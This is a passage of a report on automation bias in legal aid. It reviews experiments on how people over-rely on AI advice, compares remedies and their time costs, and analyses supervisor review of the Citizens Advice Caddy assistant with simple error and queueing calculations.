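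The students also answered narrower, yes-or-no questions about whether each part of a requirement was satisfied, so a student who rejected a wrong recommendation automatically chose the right answer. A caseworker who rejected a wrong suggestion still had to find the right answer among the remaining three or four options. Some of the difference in catch rates therefore comes from the form of the questions rather than from how carefully people checked.

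The mistakes also differed. The court tool made its own errors on real files, while experts had helped choose plausible wrong suggestions to show the caseworkers. Worledge and colleagues suggest that people and their tool may have made different kinds of mistakes, which would let each correct the other.

Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, and the trials differed in too many ways to show how much each one matters. Cited evidence seems especially important, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

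When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it if they thought a source supported the AI's answer. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so the most persuasive errors may simply have come with the most persuasive sources. Physicians were still right to take the sources seriously. The AI was correct 93% of the time when most of those who rated a question found a supporting source, compared with 66% when they did not.

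This kind of mistake is less likely with a court file because a single page can answer many of the questions, such as when a debtor last paid. A passage from a benefits manual can be genuine, current and relevant, yet omit the exception that applies to the client. A volunteer at an eviction clinic who compares a notice with a list of defects is doing work much like the students'. When she asks a chatbot whether a tenant qualifies for rental assistance, her task is closer to the caseworkers', and her supervisor should not expect her to catch errors as often as the students did.

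## Ways to reduce over-reliance and what they achieve

Telling volunteers to be careful is the easiest way to help them catch more errors, but researchers have tested several stronger remedies. For example, a tool can make reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI system's, or show them how likely an output is to be right. The better remedies reduce over-reliance without ending it, and most either take time or make people doubt correct outputs too. The experiments took place in medicine, office work and online tasks, but not in legal aid offices, so the size of the effects there is unknown.

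### Why people accept wrong answers

Checking takes effort, and people tend to skip it unless it is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. Checking also rarely finds a mistake. If a tool is right 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 checks only confirm its answer. The mistakes don't stand out, because a language model states an expired deadline as fluently as the current one.

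Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. Professional pilots made both kinds of error when previously reliable equipment gave them wrong guidance, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of work by Mosier and Skitka. A clinic volunteer makes an omission error if she misses a defect in a notice because the software did not flag it.

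In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial plants. Automation leaves operators to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and takes away the practice they need to deal with them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how far people can come to trust a system that starts well. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not prevent it.

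Time pressure seems to make over-reliance worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw an AI estimate moved their own about halfway towards it on average, whether or not the change was an improvement. They moved further when they had to hurry.

People do not always defer to AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. So the doctors were probably not copying its output, but this does not show how many of its mistakes they noticed.

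### Explanations and forced thinking

Explanations, which developers once hoped would solve over-reliance, can make it worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with tasks that included questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites the same pattern in its literature review.

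Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people's routine to make them think before accepting advice. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

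When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the explanation right away followed the AI's choice 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing function. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with a forcing function. People working without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another.

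Participants rated the system as more complex with a forcing function, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. An office that chooses a tool by asking volunteers which version they like may therefore pick the less safe one. Forcing functions were more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

### The cost of doubting correct advice

Overall accuracy in this experiment hardly changed. People found the right ingredient 56% of the time with explanations alone and 57% with forcing. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and forcing raised accuracy on those by 19 points. The averages therefore imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right.

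The same calculation can help an office decide where to use a remedy. Let *a* be the chance that an output is right, *g* the gain in accuracy when it is wrong and *l* the loss when it is right. The change in overall accuracy is then:

(1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *l*

With a tool that is right 95% of the time, a gain of 19 points when the tool is wrong and a loss of 5 when it is right would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. For every 100 outputs, the reviewer would catch about one more error but reject almost five more correct answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting an error does at least five times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. A wrong filing deadline could easily do that much harm, but a clumsy sentence in a letter would not. These figures are only illustrative, because the gain and loss would probably change with a more accurate tool.

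### Recording one's own answer first

A reviewer who commits to her own answer first can compare it with the AI output, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. Trials with language models have produced weaker results than this reasoning suggests.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked 70 American clinicians to diagnose up to six written cases. One group used a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison with their own, and could revise. Initial answers without AI scored 75%. Clinicians who answered first scored 82% after seeing the AI's analysis, and those who used AI from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that used AI from the start did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

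Because the AI alone scored 87%, clinicians who saw its analysis early mostly saw good advice. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial is weak evidence on whether answering first protects people from bad advice.

It did find a different problem, which was that the AI tended to agree with the clinician when she pasted in her answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where she had answered first, compared with 3% where she had not. A legal aid tool should therefore hide the volunteer's answer from the model until the model has produced its own. Otherwise, agreement between them will be very weak evidence that the answer is right.

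The physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues also answered before seeing the AI's advice. After seeing it, they corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones. When the AI was wrong, they still abandoned roughly a third of their right answers. No group saw the advice first, so the benefit of answering first is unclear here too.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, the evidence for it and their confidence before the software reveals its output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people cling to their own mistakes. A reviewer who has to complete the whole task before seeing the software's output saves no time on it, so an office can realistically use this method only for a few important facts.

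### Showing advice only on request

A tool that gives advice only when the reviewer asks leaves her time to think first, and people may resist advice they did not want. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults, some of whom saw AI advice by default while others had to click for it. Whether AI helped them avoid common errors of judgement depended on both how the advice was offered and the type of error.

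People can still over-rely on a chatbot when consulting it is optional. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group was offered recommendations without errors, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

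Giving advice only on request costs nothing to run, but it depends on the reviewer knowing when she needs help. A volunteer who has overlooked a defect has no reason to ask about it. Advice on request therefore suits questions she knows she cannot answer, such as one about an unfamiliar local rule, much better than it suits finding defects.

### Confidence scores

A score can direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong if it falls when the tool is given questions it can't answer reliably. A model's own confidence may not fall in those cases. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that leading models did well on established principles of Indian contract law but were often confidently wrong about recent changes to statutes, with a high-confidence error rate of up to 31.7%. A model that has learned California's old eviction deadline could be confidently wrong in the same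 way.

Comparing several models is more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw a general notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

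This trial produced the strongest recent result for any of these remedies, but it tested the notice and the ratings together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The ratings would also fail if all three models made the same error, such as relying on an outdated deadline.

Other ways of showing uncertainty have done less well. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often took extra time, and did not reliably help people judge when to rely on the model. A tool can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which people miss a problem that is present. A volunteer could similarly assume a notice is sound because the tool didn't flag it.

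### Warnings and hard stops

A warning reminds the reviewer that the output may be wrong, while a hard stop prevents her from continuing until she has done something about it. *PaperTrail* cites evidence that a simple disclaimer can be effective if it stays on the screen. Hard stops require more effort from the reviewer, and one that asks the wrong question may be no better than asking no question at all.

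In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, a second had to work out what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

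People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. They accepted significantly fewer than people who answered the "what if" questions, but the difference from people who did no exercise was not significant. Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit. But participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

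An office that wants a hard stop should therefore tie it to the specific mistake it wants to prevent. Asking "Which line demands a charge other than rent?" sends the volunteer back to the notice, while a box marked "I have checked this output" can become something volunteers tick without checking. This is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but neither wording has been tested with legal aid volunteers.

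### Training with planted errors

The physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs critically. This was not enough to stop them from doing much worse when the advice contained errors. The trial cannot show whether the training helped a little, because all of them had taken it.

Practice on realistic mistakes may teach more than a lecture, because the reviewer experiences being wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. This is weak evidence, since careful students are also more likely to discover that a citation is false, and people may check less than they claim. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combined a lecture with chatbot exercises for medical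 students, and notes that evaluation of such training remains limited.

Planted errors also let an office measure how often its software and its volunteers fail at a particular task, by testing both on practice notices with known defects. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that lawyers rarely know this rate for their tools, so they have no sound basis for checking less. The main drawback is the time a lawyer has to spend writing the notices and keeping them up to date. Staff also have to keep the practice files well away from real ones.

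### A second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors and a second catches 60% of those that remain, together they catch 84%. This assumes the two work independently. If both start from the same persuasive AI answer, the second is likely to miss many of the errors the first missed. The second reviewer should ideally read the file before seeing the AI output or the first reviewer's decision.

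None of these trials tested a second human reviewer, but the Everett trial tested an AI system as a second opinion on a person's work. After clinicians saw the AI system's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. For a legal aid office, an AI second opinion costs much less than a second lawyer, but it saves none of the first person's time.

### When a team beats its better member

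These remedies aim to make a reviewer and a tool perform better together than either does alone, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap in average performance measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

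Teams of a person and an AI did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the team did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People were 81% accurate at identifying birds and reached 90% with the AI's help. They were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and with the AI's help they reached 69%, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

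Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Teaming lowered performance on decision tasks, in which people choose from fixed options. Teams did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract the data. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. Human–AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

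In the new analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the case for dividing work step by step, although the experiments differed in other ways that could explain the result. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't necessarily mean the explanations helped anyone spot errors, because anything that makes people follow a generally accurate system tends to raise their scores.

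The result for the caseworkers who ignored many correct suggestions was close to the average. The law students who checked default judgments did a little better than the average, roughly matching a tool that was more accurate than they were working alone. Neither result justifies removing the reviewer from legal aid, because most of these experiments gave the person no information that the AI lacked, whereas a paralegal can ask the tenant what happened.

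### Loss of skill

A remedy that works in a one-hour experiment may weaken if reviewers slowly forget how to do the task themselves. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out such growths. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

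The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the fall. Such measurements are also rare, and legal aid has no comparable data. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that treats loss of skill as a gradual, long-term risk. In the Minnesota experiment, early AI help did not weaken law students' reasoning, but the experiment was too short to show whether prolonged use would.

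Unlike experienced doctors, a volunteer law student who has always had a list of suggested defects may never learn to find them unaided. An eviction clinic could have each volunteer review one notice in ten without the tool, then compare the findings with the tool's output. This would give volunteers some practice and show whether their unaided work is getting worse.

### Remedies for a tired volunteer

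An eviction clinic volunteer who has agreed with the tool's results all afternoon, and has a queue of tenants waiting, may accept its next finding of no defects without checking the notice. The table estimates how much time remedies for this over-reliance would take at a clinic that sees 42 tenants in a day, assuming a full review takes 20 minutes and the tool checks for ten possible defects.

| Remedy | Extra time | Affordable? |
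|---|---|---|
| Record two or three key facts before seeing the AI output | 42 minutes, at one minute per tenant | Yes |
| Complete the whole review by hand first | 14 hours | No |
| Have a second model check each notice, and review disagreements | About 20 minutes, if the models disagree on four notices and each takes five minutes | Yes |
| Wait 30 seconds before seeing each of the ten findings | 3.5 hours | No |
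| Answer one specific question before approving each notice | 21 minutes, at 30 seconds per tenant | Yes |
| Practise on three notices with planted errors | 15 minutes per volunteer | Yes, before a shift |
| Have a second person review every case in full | 14 hours | Only for a few high-risk cases |

Before seeing the software's version, the volunteer could write down the facts that could lose the tenant her case, such as the date she received the court papers, the amount the landlord demands and any charge other than rent. The software then shows its own version and highlights any differences. This sends the volunteer back to the notice when tiredness is most likely to make her accept what is on the screen, and it can expose a defect that the tool failed to flag.

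A second model is useful because fatigue doesn't affect it. The clinic should choose one from a different developer and give both models the current rules, and it needs permission to send client data to each. General confidence percentages and a daily reminder to be careful would cost even less, but the evidence for them is weaker.

When the volunteer and the tool disagree, she should mark the relevant line of the notice and pass it to a lawyer with both answers, because the experiments give little reason to think a hurried person can tell which answer is right.

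## Supervisor approval and how much error it removes

Passing a doubtful answer to someone more experienced helps only if that person has time to check it and notices what is wrong. Citizens Advice built supervisor review into Caddy, an AI assistant that drafts answers to advisers' questions. In an early trial, supervisors approved about 80% of the drafts without changes. Some of those drafts may still have been wrong, so the approval rate alone does not measure how many mistakes reached clients.

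### From an adviser's question to an answer

Before Caddy, trainee advisers who were stuck messaged a supervisor, who worked out the legal issues and suggested what to do. As demand grew, supervisors fell behind and clients waited longer, according to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. The Citizens Advice charity for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed Caddy with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government unit that builds software for public services. UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant* reported that they first introduced it at two centres in Greater Manchester.

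When a client phones to ask, for example, whether she will lose her benefits if her partner moves in, the adviser types a question into Caddy from their usual work chat program. Caddy searches GOV.UK, the British government's website, and AdviserNet, Citizens Advice's guidance for advisers. A language model then drafts an answer from the passages Caddy finds and links to them. In March 2025 the model was Anthropic's Claude, according to *Building Caddy*, an account by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations.

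The draft goes to a supervisor, who can edit it, add context, and approve or reject it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to *Introducing Caddy*, the tool's documentation, the adviser sees the draft only if the supervisor approves it. If the supervisor rejects it, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments instead. The adviser then explains the answer to the client in her own words.

Citizens Advice set four rules for Caddy: clients always speak to a person, a supervisor reviews every response, the tool uses only approved sources, and advisers know when information comes from AI.

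The supervisor reads the adviser's question but does not hear the client. If the adviser forgets to mention the partner's savings, which count towards a couple's joint claim, the supervisor may approve an answer that is wrong for the client. In the pilot, vague or incomplete questions produced poorer answers, so the developers planned to train advisers to write better questions and to have Caddy ask follow-up questions. The adviser can also introduce a mistake after approval by leaving out an exception when she explains the answer.

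### The trial and the differing accounts of it

*Caddy*, the government's summary of the project, reports the first results of a randomised controlled trial. Supervisors could pass 80% of the responses to advisers without revision, and generating, checking and returning an answer took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as others to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times more likely to resolve the client's problem. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from over 1,000 calls and that the advisers themselves judged whether they could resolve the problem.

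Neither account gives the rates behind these comparisons. The reported increase in confidence could be from 10% of advisers to 20%, or from 45% to 90%. Advisers also knew whether they had the tool. A supervisor's approval could reasonably make an adviser more confident, but the adviser would be just as confident in a wrong answer that the supervisor had approved by mistake.

The accounts measure time differently. Stanford Legal Design Lab reports that response times fell by 50%, from 10 minutes to 4, though that is a fall of 60%. *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (Baker, 2025) reports that the average phone call, which includes the client's explanation and the adviser's reply, fell from eight minutes to four. None of the accounts gives the supervisor's working time per answer, which an office would need to plan its staffing.

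Accounts of the study also differ on its design. Stanford Legal Design Lab describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, while the government summary describes a randomised trial and lists the six offices as a later rollout. Some accounts may have treated two separate exercises as one.

A full report would settle these questions, but i.AI does not appear to have published one. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) links to a full evaluation of another i.AI tool, but offers only "some details" for Caddy. Those details leave out how many advisers took part, how the researchers assigned them to groups, and whether anyone checked the approved answers for accuracy. According to the same article, people in control groups in i.AI's trials have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool being tested. If that happened in the Caddy trial, the results would understate the tool's effect.

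Citizens Advice had planned a national rollout for 2025. By September 2026 over 40 local offices were using Caddy and more than 70 were waiting for it, according to *Building better frontline services*, i.AI's page on its tools. The aim is to reach all 250 or so offices. The page's 90% approval rating comes from advisers who use the tool and is separate from the supervisors' 80%. The page also says Caddy sends responses for human checks "when needed", whereas the original rule required a check every time. Some offices may have relaxed the rule, or the new wording may just be imprecise.

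### Calculating the error that remains

Let *e* be the share of AI answers that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *b* the share of right answers that she spoils by changing them into wrong ones. The share of answers that are still wrong after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*b*

The errors left after review are the wrong answers the supervisor fails to correct plus the right answers she makes wrong. Suppose a tool gets 20 answers in 100 wrong. The supervisor corrects 14 of them, a catch rate of 70%, and makes 2 of the 80 right answers wrong, or 2.5%. That leaves 8 wrong answers in 100, 6 from the tool and 2 from her.

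Review reduces the number of errors only if the supervisor corrects more answers than she spoils. That becomes harder as the tool improves. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, a supervisor who corrects half the errors can spoil up to 12.5% of the right answers before her review adds more errors than it removes. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the same supervisor can spoil only 2.6%.

The formula also lets us compare a reviewed tool with one that answers the public directly. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, has no human reviewer. It was 90% accurate in its final testing, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*. If 80% of Caddy's drafts were right, supervisors would have to catch half the errors, without spoiling any correct drafts, to match that accuracy. The two tools handle different questions, though. The government designed GOV.UK Chat to avoid giving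 direct legal or financial advice on questions that depend on personal circumstances, and many people take such questions to Citizens Advice.

An office also needs an agreed standard for what counts as wrong before it can measure either *e* or *c*. Which? asked the chatbot whether a person starts paying tax on earnings of £12,570 a year. It correctly replied that they do not, but didn't mention that any earnings above that amount are taxed. One supervisor might approve that answer, while another might add the missing information.

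### What an 80% approval rate can mean

Stanford Legal Design Lab treats the 80% approval rate as showing that Caddy gave correct answers eight times out of ten. That would be true if supervisors approved every right draft and rejected every wrong one, or if their two kinds of mistake happened to cancel out. Many other combinations also produce 80 approvals in 100:

| Wrong drafts in 100 | Wrong drafts the supervisor stops | Right drafts she also changes or rejects | Drafts approved unchanged | Wrong drafts among those approved |
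|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

The first and fourth rows have the same approval rate. In the first, the tool is wrong 10% of the time and the supervisor rewrites ten sound drafts, perhaps to improve the tone. In the fourth, the tool is wrong 30% of the time and the supervisor catches two thirds of its errors. Ten wrong answers per 100 drafts therefore reach advisers, which is one in eight of the drafts she approved.

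To estimate accuracy, someone has to check a sample of the approved answers thoroughly, ideally without knowing what the supervisor decided. Recording more approval decisions would not help, because they don't measure accuracy. If the trial produced one draft per call, 1,000 calls would be enough to estimate the approval rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

Approval rates also depend on where the text goes next. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, tested an AI tool that writes letters confirming the advice a client has received. According to its *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, over 45% of more than 500 letters were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed edits that took less than two or three minutes. In healthcare, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots edited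 nearly all the AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them.

Caddy's higher approval rate is weak evidence that its drafts were better, because its supervisors have less reason to polish them. They know that the adviser will rephrase the answer, whereas a clinician who sends a message to a patient has to get the tone and detail right.

Approval rates also depend on what an office counts as an approval. Caddy lets a supervisor add context to a draft and still approve it. An office could count that as an approval because the adviser received the draft, or as a revision because the original was incomplete. Offices that want to compare their rates should record unchanged approvals, additions, corrections and rejections separately, with a reason for each correction.

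### Is a weaker tool with a lawyer safer?

An office can also use the formula to test the Stanford eviction-notice team's claim that a 70% accurate tool with a lawyer's sign-off is safer than a 95% accurate tool without one. Hagan and Al Haider argue that carefulness depends on how an office deploys the tool, so it should judge the tool and the workflow together.

The weaker tool makes 30 errors in 100 answers and the stronger one makes 5. For the weaker tool with a lawyer's review to beat the stronger tool without review, the lawyer must catch more than 83% of the errors, even if she never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If she catches 67%, 10 answers in 100 will still be wrong, twice as many as with the stronger tool alone. If she also changes 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, she must catch more than 88% of the errors. If she changes more than about 7%, the reviewed answers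 will contain more errors than the stronger tool's, even if she catches every error the weaker tool made.

The best argument for the students' claim is that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose 6 of the weaker tool's 30 errors could make a tenant lose her home, compared with 1 of the stronger tool's 5. A lawyer who corrects all 6 serious errors but only half of the other 24 catches 60% of the errors, and none of the 12 she leaves is serious. This depends on the lawyer catching serious errors more reliably than minor ones. An office would have to test that, because a serious error, such as a missing defence, can be impossible to see from the draft alone.

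An office can also have a lawyer check the more accurate tool's answers. If she caught 90% of the weaker tool's errors, 3 answers in 100 would remain wrong. With the stronger tool, she would need to catch only 40% to do as well. Her catch rate may fall when she sees an error once in 20 drafts instead of six times, but the weaker tool would leave fewer errors only if the rate fell below 40%. The students' point about oversight is therefore a good reason to keep the lawyer, but a poor reason to accept a less accurate tool unless it is much quicker or easier to check.

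### How measured catch rates differ

For the caseworkers in Los Angeles, *c* was 19% and *b*, the share of questions they got wrong despite a correct suggestion, was 27%. If they responded in the same way when reviewing a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, about 43% of the final answers would be wrong, compared with 30% if the office used the tool's answers unchecked.

The law students who reviewed default judgments corrected most of their tool's mistakes, yet the error rate fell only from about 7.3% for the tool alone to 6.3%. If the students caught 60% of the errors, the formula implies that they must also have changed about 3.6% of the right answers to wrong ones. There were about 13 right answers for every wrong one, so these new errors cancelled out most of the benefit.

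Review has removed far more error in some medical work. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made with speech recognition. That is a catch rate of about 88% if the reviewers added no errors, which would be just high enough to support the students' claim. But wrong statements of law may be harder to catch, because they can read perfectly well, whereas a wrongly transcribed word often makes a sentence absurd. Editing each note also took clinicians an average of 4.5 minutes in one simulation, longer than Caddy took to generate, check and return an answer.

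None of these figures comes from practising lawyers checking legal aid drafts, so we can't assume that a lawyer would reach 83%. Unlike the caseworkers, she can check the notice and the statute, has probably seen many similar notices and is responsible for the result, but she may have only five minutes to check a draft.

Caddy's supervisors have experience and links to the sources, so they should catch a larger share of errors than the caseworkers, though perhaps not as large a share as someone checking a date in a court file. That share could also vary by subject. For example, a supervisor who has spent ten years on debt cases may approve an answer about employment law mainly because it reads well.

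### When supervisors become the bottleneck

In AdviceUK's 2026 member survey, 51% of organisations had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity (*Trusted Advice When It Matters*, 2026). AdviceUK's *Building a National Advice Workforce Strategy* (2026) reports that experienced advisers are leaving for better-paid work. The people most able to review AI output are therefore becoming harder to keep. The Stanford teams faced the same shortage during development, when an expert might be able to review one batch of test cases a week and a supervising lawyer one a month.

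Suppose a supervisor spends 1.5 minutes on a draft she approves and 9 minutes on one she has to rewrite. If she approves 80%, she averages three minutes per draft and spends 60% of her reviewing time on the other 20%. Approving a doubtful draft instead of rewriting it saves her 7.5 minutes. When advisers are waiting, she has a strong reason to do this, and her approval rate will rise even though the tool has not improved.

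Delays also grow faster than demand. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to study access to food assistance in the United States, and the same approach works here. If questions arrive at random, a supervisor with these review times would return answers in an average of:

- 6 minutes, with 10 questions an hour;
- 12 minutes, with 15 questions an hour;
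- 30 minutes, with 18 questions an hour.

She could handle 20 questions an hour in theory, but at 18 the queue is too long for a client to stay on the phone. Under the same assumptions, an average of four minutes would mean she was receiving only about five questions an hour. Caddy's trial result may therefore depend on how many supervisors were available, and an office that adds advisers without adding supervisors should expect longer waits. It should plan for its busiest hour, since the longest queues don't show up in a daily average.

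### Letting advisers approve answers themselves

Some advisers in the Caddy pilot wanted to approve responses themselves in low-risk cases, and the team began exploring this for experienced staff. This could save a lot of time. In the example with 18 questions an hour, suppose advisers approve six routine answers an hour themselves, each of which would have taken the supervisor 1.5 minutes to pass. The average time for the remaining questions falls from 30 minutes to about 14, even though the supervisor still reviews all the difficult ones.

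The adviser also knows things the supervisor doesn't, because she has spoken to the client. She can notice, for example, that an answer about joint claims overlooks the partner's savings. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* describes a three-month experiment with a similar assistant at England's Department for Education. The assistant could not handle questions that depended on local circumstances, but it helped experts who knew those circumstances find the relevant national guidance.

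The main objection is that an adviser usually asks Caddy because she does not know the answer. The Department for Education experiment also concluded that users have to be able to recognise inaccurate answers. An adviser with ten years' experience of benefits may recognise a wrong answer about benefits but not one about employment. Permission to approve answers should therefore cover particular subjects and not come automatically with seniority.

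Whether self-approval increases errors depends on how well the office separates routine questions from difficult ones. Suppose Caddy answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Forty of the questions are routine, and Caddy gets only 2 of those wrong. A supervisor who reviews everything and catches 70% of the errors leaves 6 wrong answers. If advisers approve the routine answers instead and catch only 35% of those errors, 0.7 more wrong answers get through on average. The supervisor can make up for this by raising her catch rate on the difficult questions from 70% to 74%, which seems achievable with the time she saves.

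If the office sorts the questions badly and 8 of the 20 errors are in the routine group, self-approval lets through 2.8 more errors. To compensate, the supervisor would need to catch 93% of the errors in the other questions. A question such as "How do I appeal?" can also look routine until the adviser learns that the deadline has passed.

Stuart Pearson, who leads innovation at the charity that helped build Caddy, told SCVO's audience that Caddy met the regulatory requirements for immigration advice because a supervisor at an accredited organisation validated each response. An office that stopped having a supervisor check answers to immigration questions would need another way to meet those requirements.

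### Reusing approved answers

The Caddy team also hopes to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without further review. This could save time because many clients ask the same questions. If 200 clients a year ask how to challenge a benefits decision, reviewing each answer for three minutes takes ten hours. If an expert and a colleague instead each spent an hour checking a single answer and all its sources, the office would save about eight hours, and all 200 clients would get the same answer.

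A mistake in the bank would also reach all of them. A supervisor's approval is not enough to add an answer to the bank, because in the example where the tool is wrong 30% of the time and the supervisor catches two thirds of the errors, one in eight approved answers is wrong. Approvals are still useful for finding candidates, since an expert can first review the subjects where supervisors have approved similar answers many times.

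A stored answer that was correct for one client can go out of date or be wrong for another. Benefit rates usually change each April, and housing law differs between Wales and England. Each stored answer therefore needs an expiry date, a named person who updates it and a list of the facts that must be true for it to apply. Software that matches questions to answers by similar wording could give a tenant in Wales the English rule, so the adviser should have to confirm the listed facts before the answer appears.

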